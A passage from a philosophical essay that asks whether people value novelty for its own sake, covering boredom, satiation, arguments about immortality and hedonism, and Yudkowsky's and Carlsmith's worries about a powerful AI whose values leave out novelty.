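A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw "relative harmony" between the three in the case of boredom, but only the birdwatcher has it. The experiments fit this less well, since people in Ratner and colleagues' song experiments and O'Brien's city-tour study often chose something different that they enjoyed no more than a repeat. Whether they approved of their choices is unknown.

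The commenter also suggested strengthening approval until it could easily override wanting and liking. People could then feel wonderful all the time and still take on complex and challenging activities, because they would no longer need discomfort to make them start. This is close to Watson's description of a completely free agent, who is motivated only by his judgements of what is good. Watson thinks only God would fit that description. Under the commenter's proposal, people would still explore, as Yudkowsky wants, without needing boredom to prompt them.

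### How far valuing commits a person to wanting the desire

Lewis's definition claims too much, but valuing something is still connected to wanting to want it. Watson points out that a person's reasons for doing something are also reasons for wanting her desire to do it to move her to act. So a woman who values new experience for its own sake has a reason to keep whatever in her leads her to it and lets her appreciate it. When she is calm and understands what she would be giving up, she should see losing that part of herself as a loss, even if she accepts it for the sake of something she values more.

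Suppose someone wants to stay restless only because restlessness takes her to new places. She then has reason to keep it only as long as she needs it for that. If a list of resolutions took her to as many new places and she enjoyed them as much, she could lose her restlessness without regret. So a wish to be rid of boredom is weak evidence about whether someone values novelty, since she may think she would go on exploring without the boredom.

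The reverse inference is less certain. If a person still wants to keep her interest in novelty when it brings her no money, admiration, relief or useful knowledge, the most likely explanation is that she values novelty. But she might instead value being a curious person, as someone might want to be brave without valuing danger.

The objector is right only if people would be willing to lose their interest in novelty even when they were no longer bored and the interest did them no harm. They would also have to think they were losing nothing good. A traveller whose restlessness ended his friendships might accept a cure for it. But if he thought he was giving up something good to get his friends back, he would still value new places.

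## Dull duties and faded pleasures

The traveller who accepts the cure knows what he is giving up. The objector thinks most people would be giving up nothing, and her main evidence is how they feel about boredom when they have dull work to do. Set out in steps, her argument is:

1. People value something intrinsically only if they want to want it.
2. When people face dull duties, they wish they felt no pull towards anything newer.
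3. So people do not want to want novelty.
4. So novelty is not one of the things they value intrinsically.

The first premise is weaker than Lewis's definition of valuing, because it makes wanting to want something necessary, but not sufficient, for valuing it. It may still be false, since a man can love surprises and wish he didn't hope for them. If it is true, the argument depends on whether people have the wish in 2 and whether 3 follows from it.

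### What people wish away when a duty bores them

Most people will recognize the wish, and not only from tax forms. In *The Moral Dimensions of Boredom*, Elpidorou (2017) mentions a father bored with his children, a judge bored with justice and a doctor bored with caring for others. He writes that people usually consider such boredom wrong and a sign of bad character. Medieval Christians took a similar view of acedia, a listlessness that afflicted monks and hermits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boredom*, anyone bored by the life God had ordained for them was thought to have something wrong with their soul.

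These cases support the objector more than the tax form does. The woman with the form finds her boredom inconvenient, but the father thinks of his more as people think of bloodlust, and he may be ashamed of it even if it never leads him to neglect his children.

But what the father is ashamed of depends on what bores him. If the fortieth game of snakes and ladders bores him, he can tell himself that he loves his daughter and has had enough of the game. If his daughter bores him, he may fear that he doesn't care about her enough. He would have the same fear if he ignored her to reread an old newspaper, so his shame doesn't have to mean that he thinks badly of wanting new things. He may also be ashamed mostly because he thinks he ought to be. One LessWrong commenter suggested that people tend to have feelings about their feelings when the latter go against social norms. That would be a reason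 to distrust both the father's shame and people who say they are proud of their curiosity.

The second premise also assumes that bored people want something newer. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun describes a graduate student who was bored with her dissertation and spent hours in inane chat groups, although she knew she would get more out of a book. As Fok explains in *Boredom* (2026), Calhoun thinks bored people want to escape from a "should". Reading a good book on the wrong subject would have been a small rebellion against the dissertation, but the chat groups were a bigger one because nobody is ever supposed to be reading them. Fok rarely gets bored with crochet, which is extremely repetitive, and thinks this is because it isn't a "should".

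If Calhoun is right, the woman with the tax form wants a break from obligation, so her wish to be rid of that desire isn't evidence about novelty. But chat groups also supply new messages all day, so the student may have wanted novelty that took no effort. And people get bored with games they have no obligation to play. Calhoun's theory probably explains part of what people feel about dull duties, and some of the rest may well be a desire for something new.

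Some bored people don't need the pull of other things to disappear, as long as they can resist it. Bertrand Russell thought that a happy life requires some ability to endure boredom, and that all great lives have contained uninteresting stretches. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he may have confused lives that are boring to live with quiet lives that only look boring from outside. Still, a woman who could finish the form in an hour might not mind finding it dull. She would want more patience, and could have it without losing any of her interest in other things.

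### Four ways to feel about being bored or interested

People can be glad or sorry to be bored, and glad or sorry to be interested. The tax form is an example of only one of the four combinations:

| | Glad | Sorry |
|---|---|---|
| Bored | A player is tired of a game she has exhausted | A woman is bored by her tax form |
| Interested | A scientist is absorbed in her research | A man can't stop keeping up a daily streak |

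A player who has solved every level of a puzzle game opens it one evening out of habit, finds it dull and closes it. She is pleased to be bored with it, because it has nothing left to offer her, and she would have been worried if it had gone on gripping her.

The scientist is glad that unanswered questions attract her. She has no boredom to approve of, so this is some evidence that she approves of her interest in new things. The evidence is weak, because she may only be glad to have a job she enjoys.

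A man has practised on a language app for 900 days in a row. He stopped learning anything long ago, and every night he repeats the easiest lesson to keep his streak. Unlike the woman with the tax form, who doesn't want her boredom, he wishes he would get bored and stop, as the player did. Someone who still attends a club's weekly dinner years after her friends have left, and keeps hoping to get tired of it, is in the same position.

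The objector says that people would switch boredom off if they could, so she has to explain why this man would switch it on. She might answer that he only wants to stop caring about the streak, and would be happy to do so without feeling restless. This is probably true, but he would still be asking to become less content with repetition. If people wanted only to be less bored, he would have no complaint, because the streak doesn't bore him enough to make him stop.

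### From one evening to a whole life

Suppose the woman with the tax form has two switches on her desk. One turns off her boredom with the form until she has signed it. The other permanently turns off all her boredom and all her interest in new things. The second premise implies that she would press the first switch. The objector can reach 3 only if she would also press the second switch, and the tax form example doesn't show that she would.

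The same reasoning would apply to friendship. While the woman is filling in the form, she also wants to call a friend, and she wishes she didn't, because the call would take an hour. If wishing a desire away for one evening meant not wanting to have it at all, she wouldn't want to want her friends' company, and by the first premise she wouldn't value it intrinsically either. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, so the step from 2 to 3 must be faulty.

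The objector could reply that boredom is different because people regret it nearly every time. It may well seem that way to them, since boredom lasts longest when they can't act on it. Suppose someone starts twenty dull magazines and television programmes in a week and drops each after a minute. She also spends two hours on a dull duty. The duty accounts for 120 of her 140 minutes of boredom, or 86%. But on 20 of the 21 occasions when she was bored, her boredom quickly led her to stop doing something that wasn't worth her time. If she remembers her boredom by how long it lasted rather than how often it occurred, she will think of it as almost entirely useless.

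The second premise could also be true of every duty while 3 is false. Someone could wish never to be bored by anything she has to do and still want to get bored with games, films and conversations once they have nothing more to offer her. She would be exempting her duties from the things people should get bored with, much as Yudkowsky exempts breathing and thinking.

### Whether people want boredom only for its uses

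The objector can accept all this and still say that nobody wants boredom for its own sake. The player is glad to be bored because it frees her evenings, and the man with the streak wants to be bored for the same reason.

Some defenders of boredom would agree. In *The Quiet Alarm*, Elpidorou (2015) compares boredom to pain, which is unpleasant but necessary for living well. He describes Edward Gibson, a 1920s vaudeville performer who let audience members stick 50 or 60 pins into him twice a day. Gibson once burned himself on a hot stove and noticed only because of the smell. In *The Good of Boredom*, Elpidorou argues similarly that passing boredom helps to regulate a person's life and can contribute to personal growth.

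A person who wants boredom for these reasons wants it as a warning, like a smoke alarm. If a dial on her wrist warned her just as reliably, she would no longer need the feeling. The objector is probably right that nobody would keep the discomfort of boredom if it weren't useful to them.

But most people's reasons for wanting to stop being bored are practical too, like the woman's wish to be in bed by ten. If a practical wish to stay bored isn't evidence that people value novelty, a practical wish to stop being bored shouldn't count as evidence against it. The objector would then have to give up the tax form example, which provides most of her support for the second premise.

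She also has to say what boredom is useful for. The player may want to get bored with old games so that she moves on to games unlike any she has played. She may want boredom as a means to novelty and still value novelty for its own sake, like the birdwatcher who keeps her desire for new species because it gets her out of bed. Yudkowsky could therefore agree that the feeling of boredom is useful only as an alarm, because his claim is about the value of the novelty it prompts people to seek.

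The objector may ask for an example of someone who values novelty for its own sake. The scientist is the most promising candidate of the four, since she isn't bored or trying to escape anything. But she also gets pleasure, knowledge and a salary from her work, and without them she might not be glad that new questions attract her.

### Boredom as a fault of character

A critic of boredom could also give a reason for losing it that isn't practical. In a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, the best people do what is right wholeheartedly. Those who have to overcome reluctance to do the same thing are merely self-controlled, and rank below them. On this view, the woman with the tax form would be a better person if she filled it in without reluctance, so she has reason to want to lose her boredom even if the form gets done either way.

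Frankfurt thought boredom was bad for a different reason. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he wrote that bored people don't care about what is in front of them. Their attention weakens, and they lose what he called "psychic vitality". He thought this threatened the active self, so people who avoid boredom are protecting something more important than their comfort. If he is right, the objector's comparison with scratching an itch makes boredom sound too trivial. If the danger is caring about nothing, a pill that removed only the discomfort would leave the danger in place. Frankfurt's account gives people a reason to find something they care about, whether or not it is new.

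Yao (2015), in *Boredom and the Divided Mind*, disagrees with both the tradition and Frankfurt. Frankfurt thought that people's interest in things is what gives those things value. Yao points out that if so, anyone who could take an interest in everything would be better off, whatever their circumstances, yet people find this idea unsettling. John Rawls imagined a mathematician whose great pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Yao thinks the man seems strange partly because the counting is pointless, but mostly because it is boring. Jigsaw puzzles are pointless too, but people who enjoy them don't seem strange.

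Yao thinks boredom is a little like perception, in that it responds to features of an activity, such as repetition, and can be accurate or mistaken. A driver who finds the Nevada desert dull may look more carefully and discover that she had missed the colours and the patterns in the rock. Another driver may see all of them and still be bored because she prefers cities. But a person who is never bored probably isn't noticing much.

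People can also be bored by something they know is good. Yao's example is Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought it was on the whole the best book ever written on moral theory, but complained that readers finish it remembering little or nothing. On Frankfurt's view, the father who is bored by his daughter's game doesn't care about it, whereas on Yao's view he can think the game matters a great deal and still find it tedious.

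Yao then imagines two biology students, Edith and Victoria, who have to count blades of grass for a research project. They can't listen to the radio or daydream, because the task takes their full attention. After half an hour, Edith wants to stretch her legs, get more coffee and check her email, though her legs aren't stiff and she doesn't need the coffee. She makes herself carry on. Victoria also sees that the work is boring, but she isn't tempted to stop. Yao suggests she may be in something like a meditative calm.

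The tradition ranks Victoria above Edith. Yao grants that Victoria suffers less and has real virtues, such as patience, but denies that this settles who has the better character. Edith's boredom is an accurate response to a boring task. It may also come from a quick, discerning mind that soon wants something new. Sherlock Holmes, for example, is easily bored because his mind is so sharp and energetic. Jane Austen's Emma meddles in her neighbours' love lives partly because she is spoiled and impatient, but also because she is clever and has nobody at home to talk to. Yao adds that the desire for novelty for its own sake, which can accompany boredom, seems to underlie creativity and spontaneity.

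This weakens the idea that a good person would want to stop being bored by dull duties, but it may not give anyone a reason to want to stay bored by them. Readers may admire Holmes's restless mind, but he complains that it is "like a racing engine, tearing itself to pieces", and takes cocaine when he has no cases. If he could lose his boredom and keep his intelligence, he might well choose to. Victoria's example also makes it harder to argue that intelligence and boredom must go together. She sees as clearly as Edith how boring the grass is, so we can at least imagine someone who recognizes dullness without being troubled by it.

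Yao's point holds if Edith cares about being a certain kind of person. She may like having a mind that is impatient with dull things, and regard the bad half-hours with the grass as part of having it. She wouldn't then swap her boredom for a dial, because she wouldn't be keeping it as an alarm. She wouldn't need to enjoy being bored, just as someone who wants to be a loving parent doesn't need to enjoy worrying about her children. But she could value this kind of character without thinking that new experiences are good in themselves.

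### Pleasures people would like to have back

The tax form is a poor example for the objector because the woman's wish is obviously practical. *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity* (Wei Dai, 2009) gives two examples without this weakness. A music lover regrets that his favourite piece no longer affects him as deeply as it did when he first heard it. A wife wishes she were as in love with her husband as she used to be. Wei Dai thinks they might well edit away their boredom if they could, though he warns that doing so would be dangerous. Neither has a deadline to meet, and the wife wants to love her husband more for its own sake, not so that she can get something else done.

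Both suffer from satiation more than boredom, so they don't necessarily want anyone or anything new. A man can wish that an old quartet still made him cry and also look forward to hearing a new one tomorrow. Getting the old feeling back would add to his pleasures and need not reduce his curiosity.

What he misses also matters. He may want to hear the piece as he first heard it, without knowing what was coming, in which case he misses its novelty and his regret is evidence against the objector. Or he may want it to move him as much as it did then, even though he now knows every bar. We could find out by asking whether he would rather forget the piece and discover it again, or remember it and get the full feeling back. The wife would probably keep her memories. She may miss the excitement of getting to know her husband, but few people would forget twenty years of marriage to have it again.

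A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suggested that people may actively value not getting bored in some parts of life, such as sexual fidelity and the desires they consider central to who they are. This limits the value of novelty, but Yudkowsky already exempts activities close to a person's identity. A marriage can qualify, since a couple can stay together for fifty years and keep finding new things to talk about.

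Wei Dai mainly wanted to compare boredom with scope insensitivity, people's tendency to care only a little more about many victims than about a few. Someone who would pay ten pounds to see a film wouldn't pay a thousand to see it a hundred times, and most people wouldn't pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred strangers as to save one. Yudkowsky treats boredom as a gift to treasure and scope insensitivity as an error to correct, and Wei Dai wanted to know what justifies the difference.

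Wei Dai separates what people feel from what they decide. Saving two lives doesn't feel twice as good as saving one, but a person can still decide to count the second life as much as the first. People on LessWrong use the slogan "Shut up and multiply" to urge this, but nobody urges people to watch a film a hundred times as though it didn't bore them. He suggests that people value watching a film only for the good feelings it gives them, while at least some people value saving lives apart from how it feels. He concludes that any argument for valuing lives in this way should not apply equally well to films. For example, the good feeling people get from the thought of saving lives isn't enough to justify it, since people feel good about films too.

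One commenter thought the difference could be a matter of scale. Suppose that watching a film n times and having n people in the world are each worth √n. One viewing is then worth 1, and a hundred viewings are worth only 10. But with about eight billion people already alive, saving one adds roughly 0.0000056 and saving a hundred adds roughly 0.00056, which is a hundred times as much. So the same curve could produce both patterns. Another commenter objected that the curve is nearly flat by that point. This is a serious problem, because it makes saving a stranger's life worth less than a hundred-thousandth of watching a film for the first time.

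Other commenters noticed that the comparison is unfair because it sets a hundred showings of one film against a hundred different people. A fair comparison would match the repeated showings with saving the same person a hundred times, or match the hundred strangers with a hundred different films, all of which a viewer might happily pay to see. This supports Yudkowsky's different treatment of the two patterns, and it fits Yao's idea that boredom can be accurate, since the hundredth showing really is the same as the earlier ones. Someone who feels no more for a hundred strangers than for one is overlooking ninety-nine people.

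But this doesn't refute the objector, who can accept that boredom detects sameness accurately and still deny that sameness is bad. If Wei Dai is right that people value films only for the feelings films give them, a viewer who felt as much at the hundredth showing as at the first would have no reason to watch a different film.

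## Whether repetition is bad when nobody is bored

Someone who enjoyed every showing of a film as much as the first could watch it every day for ten thousand years without getting bored. Anyone who thinks novelty matters only as relief from boredom has to say that a different film would add nothing to his life. Most people would probably pity him anyway. They may be noticing that his life is missing something, or they may just be imagining how bored they would be in his place.

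### Minds that are content to repeat themselves

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that replays one excellent experience until the end of time. This mind is in the same position as the viewer, and it is content whether or not it remembers the earlier replays. If it remembers them, the millionth replay differs slightly from the first because it comes with a long memory. If it forgets each one, every replay seems like the first.

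*Value is Fragile* also describes a mind that keeps feeling it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. Yudkowsky calls its future boring and repetitive because its sense of novelty is false. But the mind could feel as if it had proved a theorem one day and found a planet the next. Those experiences would be new to it even though neither discovery was real, so the mind could be deluded without its future being repetitive.

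By contrast, a third mind in the essay makes genuine discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible, but he thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist. So real novelty isn't enough for him unless someone experiences it.

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) contains a less bleak case. Peer, a software copy of a human, lives in a simulated world and has programmed himself to take up a new passion at random intervals. Late in the novel he spends his days making table legs on a lathe. He has made more than 160,000 and finds the work completely absorbing. His earlier passions included higher mathematics and writing comic operas, and he knows another passion will eventually replace this one.

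An ordinary woodworker would presumably have got bored and moved on long before the thousandth leg. Peer enjoys the legs as much as he enjoyed the mathematics, so on the objector's view neither was a better use of his time. Anyone who disagrees has to say what the years of mathematics had that the years at the lathe lack. Novelty is one answer, but mathematics is also harder and, some would say, more important.

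### Whether an endless life must become tedious

The best-known argument against living forever concerns people who do get bored. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos takes an elixir that stops her ageing. After three hundred years she finds life so dull that she gives up the elixir and dies. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would end up like her.

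Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, set out Williams's argument in steps. Some desires, such as the desire for water, matter only to someone who is going to be alive anyway. Others, such as wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, give a person a reason to stay alive. Williams called these categorical desires. Given enough time, she will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she now has. She will then either be intolerably bored, with nothing to live for, or have acquired completely different desires, which would make her so unlike her present self that she has no reason now to want that future.

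In Williams's account, Elina's boredom is more than discomfort, because she no longer wants anything enough to live for it. The objector might offer her the pill that ends boredom, but if it removed only the discomfort, she would be calm and still have no reason to take the elixir.

Pereira and Timmerman illustrate the worry about changed desires with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty happy years, but she would come to hate the sports she likes, lose touch with her closest friends and take up projects that now seem bizarre to her. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse the treatment. Peer changes his own desires in a similar way every time his program runs.

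Sophie-Grace Chappell answers that in a long life old projects continue while new ones begin, like overlapping threads in a rope. Peer's projects don't overlap, which may be part of what makes him disturbing. Marya Schechtman replies that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. David Benatar objects that a small child has almost none of the desires she will have as an adult, so by Williams's reasoning she would have no reason to grow up.

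Other critics doubt that boredom is inevitable. In *Why Immortality is Not so Bad*, Fischer (1994) distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone may want to climb Everest only once, but she can enjoy her favourite song again and again if she doesn't play it on a loop. A summary of Fischer's paper on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) stresses that even repeatable pleasures need a suitable pattern over time.

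In McAlister's model of soft drinks, where half the caffeine wears off each day, spacing out the drinks could work indefinitely. If the drinker has a Coke every day, the amount left over from earlier Cokes climbs towards 9 units, and each new Coke takes her to almost 18, far above her ideal of 10. If she has one a week, the leftover amount never exceeds about 0.07, however long she keeps it up, so every Coke appeals to her about as much as the first.

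But the model assumes that appetite recovers completely. Suppose each hearing of a song permanently removed 0.1% of its remaining appeal. After a thousand hearings it would have 37% of its original appeal, and after ten thousand practically none, even if she heard it only once a year. The experiments on yogurt and museum visits can't rule this out, because a loss that small wouldn't show up in a few repeats.

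Shelly Kagan suspects that people would run out of interest in this way. He imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art and finds that even works she hasn't seen before are no longer new in a way that engages her. Fischer and his co-author Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin think this can't be true of everything. They say it would be absurd to claim that after a certain number of close friendships, another would add nothing to a person's life. They also point out that someone who wants to read every novel will never finish, because people keep writing them.

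In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) question whether repetition leads to the kind of boredom Williams had in mind. They distinguish situational boredom, with a particular activity or setting, from habitual boredom, a lasting lack of interest in things generally. Repetition can easily cause situational boredom, but someone who is tired of one song can put on another. Elina's boredom is habitual, so Williams needed to show that enough repetition would make everyone habitually bored. Bortolotti and Nagasawa conclude that he gave no persuasive argument for this.

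### Caring about the same things forever

The debate so far has been about desires. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), thinks this is a mistake and begins with a puzzle about Elina. On Williams's view, a person remains the same person only if she keeps some of her categorical desires. If Elina has lost all of hers, then by Williams's test she no longer exists and can't be bored. If she still has some but they no longer grip her, something other than desire must explain why she has stopped identifying with them. Mitchell-Yellin follows Watson in suggesting that her values explain this.

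Getting what one wants affects desires and values differently. Once a woman has the watch she wanted, it makes no sense for her to go on wanting to get it, but she can go on valuing it. Even after owning it for years, she can still think it is a good watch, get upset when it is scratched, and want to look after it. Mitchell-Yellin's other examples include lifelong Red Sox fans and a woman who holds her dying husband's hand after more than sixty years of marriage.

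On this account a person could care about the same things forever. Mitchell-Yellin thinks she should worry more about losing what she cares about than about repetition. Her husband may die, and the coast where she likes to walk may disappear. She could still wish they existed and treasure her memories of them, but she could no longer look after them.

Novelty fits awkwardly into this account because nobody can keep it the way they keep a watch. Once a birdwatcher has seen a species, it is no longer new to her. She can enjoy novelty only while the world still contains things she hasn't met, so an unchanging world would threaten her as a changing one threatens the owner of a watch.

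### Repeats that nobody remembers

Forgetting could also protect people from boredom. Pereira and Timmerman explain that Christopher Belshaw thinks a twentieth performance of *Hamlet* would bore him largely because he would remember the other nineteen. An immortal reader with an ordinary memory could read through a library, forget the plots and start again, enjoying the books as much each time.

Roy Perrett calls such a life "nauseating" because the reader keeps forgetting whatever progress she has made, even though she isn't bored. This complaint applies to some activities better than others. It would be sad if she spent ten years looking for a proof that she had already found and forgotten forty times. It is less clear what she loses by rereading a comic novel, since she was never reading it to make progress.

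Aaron Smuts argues that, with infinite time, people would forget that anyone had discovered calculus, and somebody could again have the experience of being the first to discover it. Pereira and Timmerman reply that seeming to be first is not the same accomplishment as being first. Someone who agrees with them wants actual novelty, at least in her achievements, and not just the feeling of it.

### Pleasures that add nothing the second time

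In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) defends hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. Bramble also holds that a purely repeated pleasure, one that feels no different from pleasures a person has already had, adds nothing in itself to how well her life goes as a whole. Bramble therefore disagrees with the objector, although a hedonist might be expected to agree.

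The claim is meant to address the case of Porky, a character invented by the philosopher Fred Feldman. Porky spends his life in a pigsty having sex with the pigs. He enjoys himself enormously, and Feldman specifies that he is never in pain, lonely or bored. Hardly anyone thinks he is better off than a person with an ordinary life, however long he goes on. Some hedonists say he is better off, and that people resist this conclusion because they mistake his lack of dignity or achievement for a lack of well-being.

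Bramble thinks a hedonist can agree with the common view because Porky misses the most pleasurable pleasures, which Bramble believes include those of love, learning and art. People underrate these pleasures because they build up slowly, have no location in the body and require attention to something else, which makes them harder to notice than bodily pleasures. Porky's pleasures also soon stop offering anything new. By contrast, coming to love one person feels different from coming to love another, and learning algebra feels different from learning to ride a bicycle. A great film can offer new pleasures each time someone watches it.

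Chris Heathwood objected that Porky could vary his routine with new farms, new animals and drugs. Bramble replies that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same pleasures, because Porky doesn't care about the scenery or get to know the pigs.

The hardest cases for Bramble's view are harmless pleasures that repeat. Mary enjoys her coffee every morning, presumably in the same way each time. A man walks past a gardenia, his favourite flower, and smells it as he has a hundred times before. He finds the scent glorious and is glad to be alive, but on Bramble's view the pleasure may add nothing in itself to his life.

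Bramble replies that many apparent repeats contain something slightly new, such as a new conversation over the same coffee. Bramble also argues that a pure repeat can still be useful, because it relaxes people and keeps them going until the next new pleasure.

These replies make the theory difficult to test. Bramble also argues that people are poor judges of their own experience, and quotes a case of someone who notices the whine of his refrigerator only when it stops. If so, Mary can't be sure whether this morning's coffee felt exactly like yesterday's. Whenever a repeat seems valuable, a defender of the theory can say that it wasn't a pure repeat. We can avoid this problem by stipulating that the gardenia smells exactly as it did before and that the man gets nothing else out of it. Many people would still think the moment was good for him.

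Bramble defines harming someone as making her life as a whole go worse in some respect than it otherwise would have gone. This definition leads to a more troubling result, that killing Porky painlessly wouldn't harm him if he had nothing ahead of him but pure repeats. The same is true of the contented viewer after his first few showings.

*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) raises another problem for Bramble, a dilemma about whether repeated pains count. Suppose first that repeated pains, like repeated pleasures, don't count. Two people have each had one day of the greatest bliss and one day of the worst agony. One then repeats the bliss forever and the other repeats the agony forever. Everything after the second day is a repeat, so on this view their lives go equally well, which is very hard to believe.

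Suppose that repeated pains count but repeated pleasures don't. A woman has a thousand identical days, each containing a pleasure worth 10 and a slight headache worth −1. Only the first pleasure counts, but every headache counts, so her total is 10 − 1,000 = −990. On this view, she would have been better off dying on the first evening, even though she enjoyed each day's pleasure far more than she minded the headache.

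On a milder theory, repeats are worth less than the first instance but still worth something. Suppose the second instance of a pleasure is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. A million cups of coffee are then worth about as much as 14 first cups. Porky would need about 10⁴³ repeats to match a hundred different pleasures of the same strength, which comes close to the common view of him. But the hundredth gardenia would be worth only a hundredth of the first, and any theory on which it is worth more would let Porky match those hundred pleasures with fewer repeats.

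Bramble also considers the objector's claim that variety is good only because people stop enjoying things without it. He agrees that variety is good for this reason but thinks it is also good in itself. He speculates that people lose interest in familiar things partly because they sense that these have fewer new pleasures left. Boredom would then be something like a perception of declining value, as Yao suggests, whereas on the objector's view boredom causes the decline.

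### Living a boring life without feeling bored

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which technology has solved every practical problem. People there never have to feel bored, because they can safely alter their brains to feel joy or fascination whenever they like. Bostrom treats whether their lives would *be* boring as a separate question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the remaining worry is that these people would be wrong to feel happy and fulfilled.

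Bostrom thinks that only some kinds of value run out. A person might get everything interesting out of Shakespeare in a few decades of study, but her 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. Bramble would say that almost all her cups of tea were worthless in themselves. Bostrom thinks they add enjoyment to her life, though presumably not interest.

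If a life is interesting to the extent that it contains new things, it is probably most interesting in infancy. Bostrom jokes that his lectures can't interest his audience as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. He suggests that adults have gained sophistication in return. Few adults think their lives have been nearly worthless since infancy, so either novelty matters less than its defenders suppose or a little sophisticated novelty makes up for losing a lot of the simple kind.

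He also says that a life with no room left for growth could still be varied, like a kaleidoscope that keeps producing new patterns according to fixed rules. Yudkowsky would ask whether a person could learn anything from the patterns. If she couldn't, they would be like the video game whose colours change slightly each time.

Bostrom suggests that someone who ran out of interesting art could adjust her standard of interestingness so that finer differences counted. But if she can make her life less boring by changing the standard, it is hard to see what this achieves that changing her feelings would not. A critic who thought the old standard was correct would say she had only stopped noticing how boring her life was.

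The reviewer doubts that Bostrom's future would offer as much as Bostrom thinks. Bostrom expects people to keep playing sports. The reviewer imagines a computer that always predicts exactly how much a weightlifter will be able to lift, based on his genes and training. Each record would still be new, but the contest would be dull because nobody could be surprised. This suggests that people want uncertainty as well as novelty.

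The reviewer also regrets that Bostrom didn't set a story in his utopia, and isn't confident they could write one in which the characters' lives seem happy and meaningful. That may be a sign that the utopia lacks something, but it may also be because stories depend on trouble. Many happy months in ordinary lives would make poor stories too.

### What the contented repeaters lack

People could be uneasy about these lives because they contain nothing new, because they contain no achievements, or because they are out of touch with reality. Or the unease could be a mistake that comes from failing to imagine not being bored. Most of the thought experiments lack several good things at once, which makes the explanations difficult to separate:

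| Life | Anything new? | Any achievement? | In touch with reality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mind replaying one experience | No | No | Probably not |
| The mind with false feelings | Only its feelings | No | No |
| Peer at his lathe | Very little | A little | Only a simulated world |
| The forgetful reader | Not after the first reading | A little, soon forgotten | Yes |
| The tea drinker, at tea | No | No | Yes |

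There is a serious possibility that people fail to imagine what the replaying mind's future would be like for it. They may get bored on its behalf when they try to picture that future, and even reading the phrase "over and over and over again" is tiring.

This can't explain why people are uneasy about the mind with false feelings. Every moment of its life feels fresh, so someone who imagined that life perfectly would find nothing dull in it. The obvious complaint is that its discoveries and friendships aren't real. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point with his experience machine, which could give anyone plugged into it any experience they liked. Since those experiences could be as varied as anyone wanted, a refusal to plug in isn't evidence about whether repetition is bad.

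Loss of achievement explains much of the difference between Peer's table legs and his mathematics. It also fits a case that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz uses against Williams. Metz thinks that even if Mother Teresa had been bored by every moment of her work with the sick, her life would still have been meaningful because she helped so many people. A person could therefore have either boredom or an empty life without the other.

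To test the value of novelty alone, we need a repetitive life that lacks nothing else. Suppose a lighthouse keeper lights the same lamp every night for a thousand years. He is never bored, he knows exactly what he is doing, and he saves many ships. A second keeper saves as many ships and enjoys her work as much, but she must master a new kind of lamp every year. If her life seems better than his, we can't explain the difference by boredom, contact with reality, or the achievement of saving ships.

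Many people would probably choose her life over his. They might do so because she learns more, so novelty is again hard to separate from knowledge. But it would be strange to call his life nearly worthless, or to say that he wasted every night after the first. The example supports the view that novelty makes a life better, but counts against the view that a life without it has almost no value.

### Whether losing one value ruins the future

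Yudkowsky holds the stronger view that losing any one of several human values, including novelty, could make the future worthless. He expects a very powerful artificial mind to shape the future according to whatever values it has, so he concludes that leaving novelty out of those values would be a disaster.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, looks for a formal argument behind this claim in his essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024). The closest he finds is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree about the ordinary options that people choose among. But a very powerful agent searches a far larger range, where the best option by one set of values may be no better than a random option by the other.

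The most pleasant days people can have now usually contain some variety, because repetition bores people. Someone who chose days for pleasure alone would therefore get a fair amount of novelty without trying. But an agent that also chose for pleasure alone, and could remove boredom, would find days with more pleasure and no novelty at all, and would choose those.

Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because it leaves open when or why the two standards would differ. He also mentions Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of slight difference. Removing all concern for novelty is a large change to one value, so the example wouldn't show that every small error in a mind's values is as dangerous.

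The argument also leaves a gap. It explains why a powerful agent might eliminate novelty if it didn't care about it, but not why a future without novelty would be worth so little. Suppose a mind has 1,000 days to fill and can choose from 1,000 different experiences, with pleasures spread evenly from 9 to 10. If it cares only about pleasure, it will choose the best experience every day and get 10,000. Having each experience once would give it 9,500. So it gives up all its variety for an average gain of half a point a day. How bad this is depends on what newness is worth:

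| What counts | Each experience once | The best one 1,000 times | Replay as a share of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure | 9,500 | 10,000 | 105% |
| Pleasure, plus 1 for anything new | 10,500 | 10,001 | 95% |
| Pleasure, plus 10 for anything new | 19,500 | 10,010 | 51% |
| Pleasure, but repeats add nothing | 9,500 | 10 | 0.1% |

Even if newness is worth as much as the greatest pleasure available, the repetitive future keeps half its value. It becomes nearly worthless only if repeats add almost nothing, as Bramble believes. Yudkowsky could say that pleasure counts only if it is novel, rather than treating novelty as an extra value added to pleasure. That would give the result in the last row, but it would also make the hundredth gardenia worthless, along with the lighthouse keeper's contentment after the first night.

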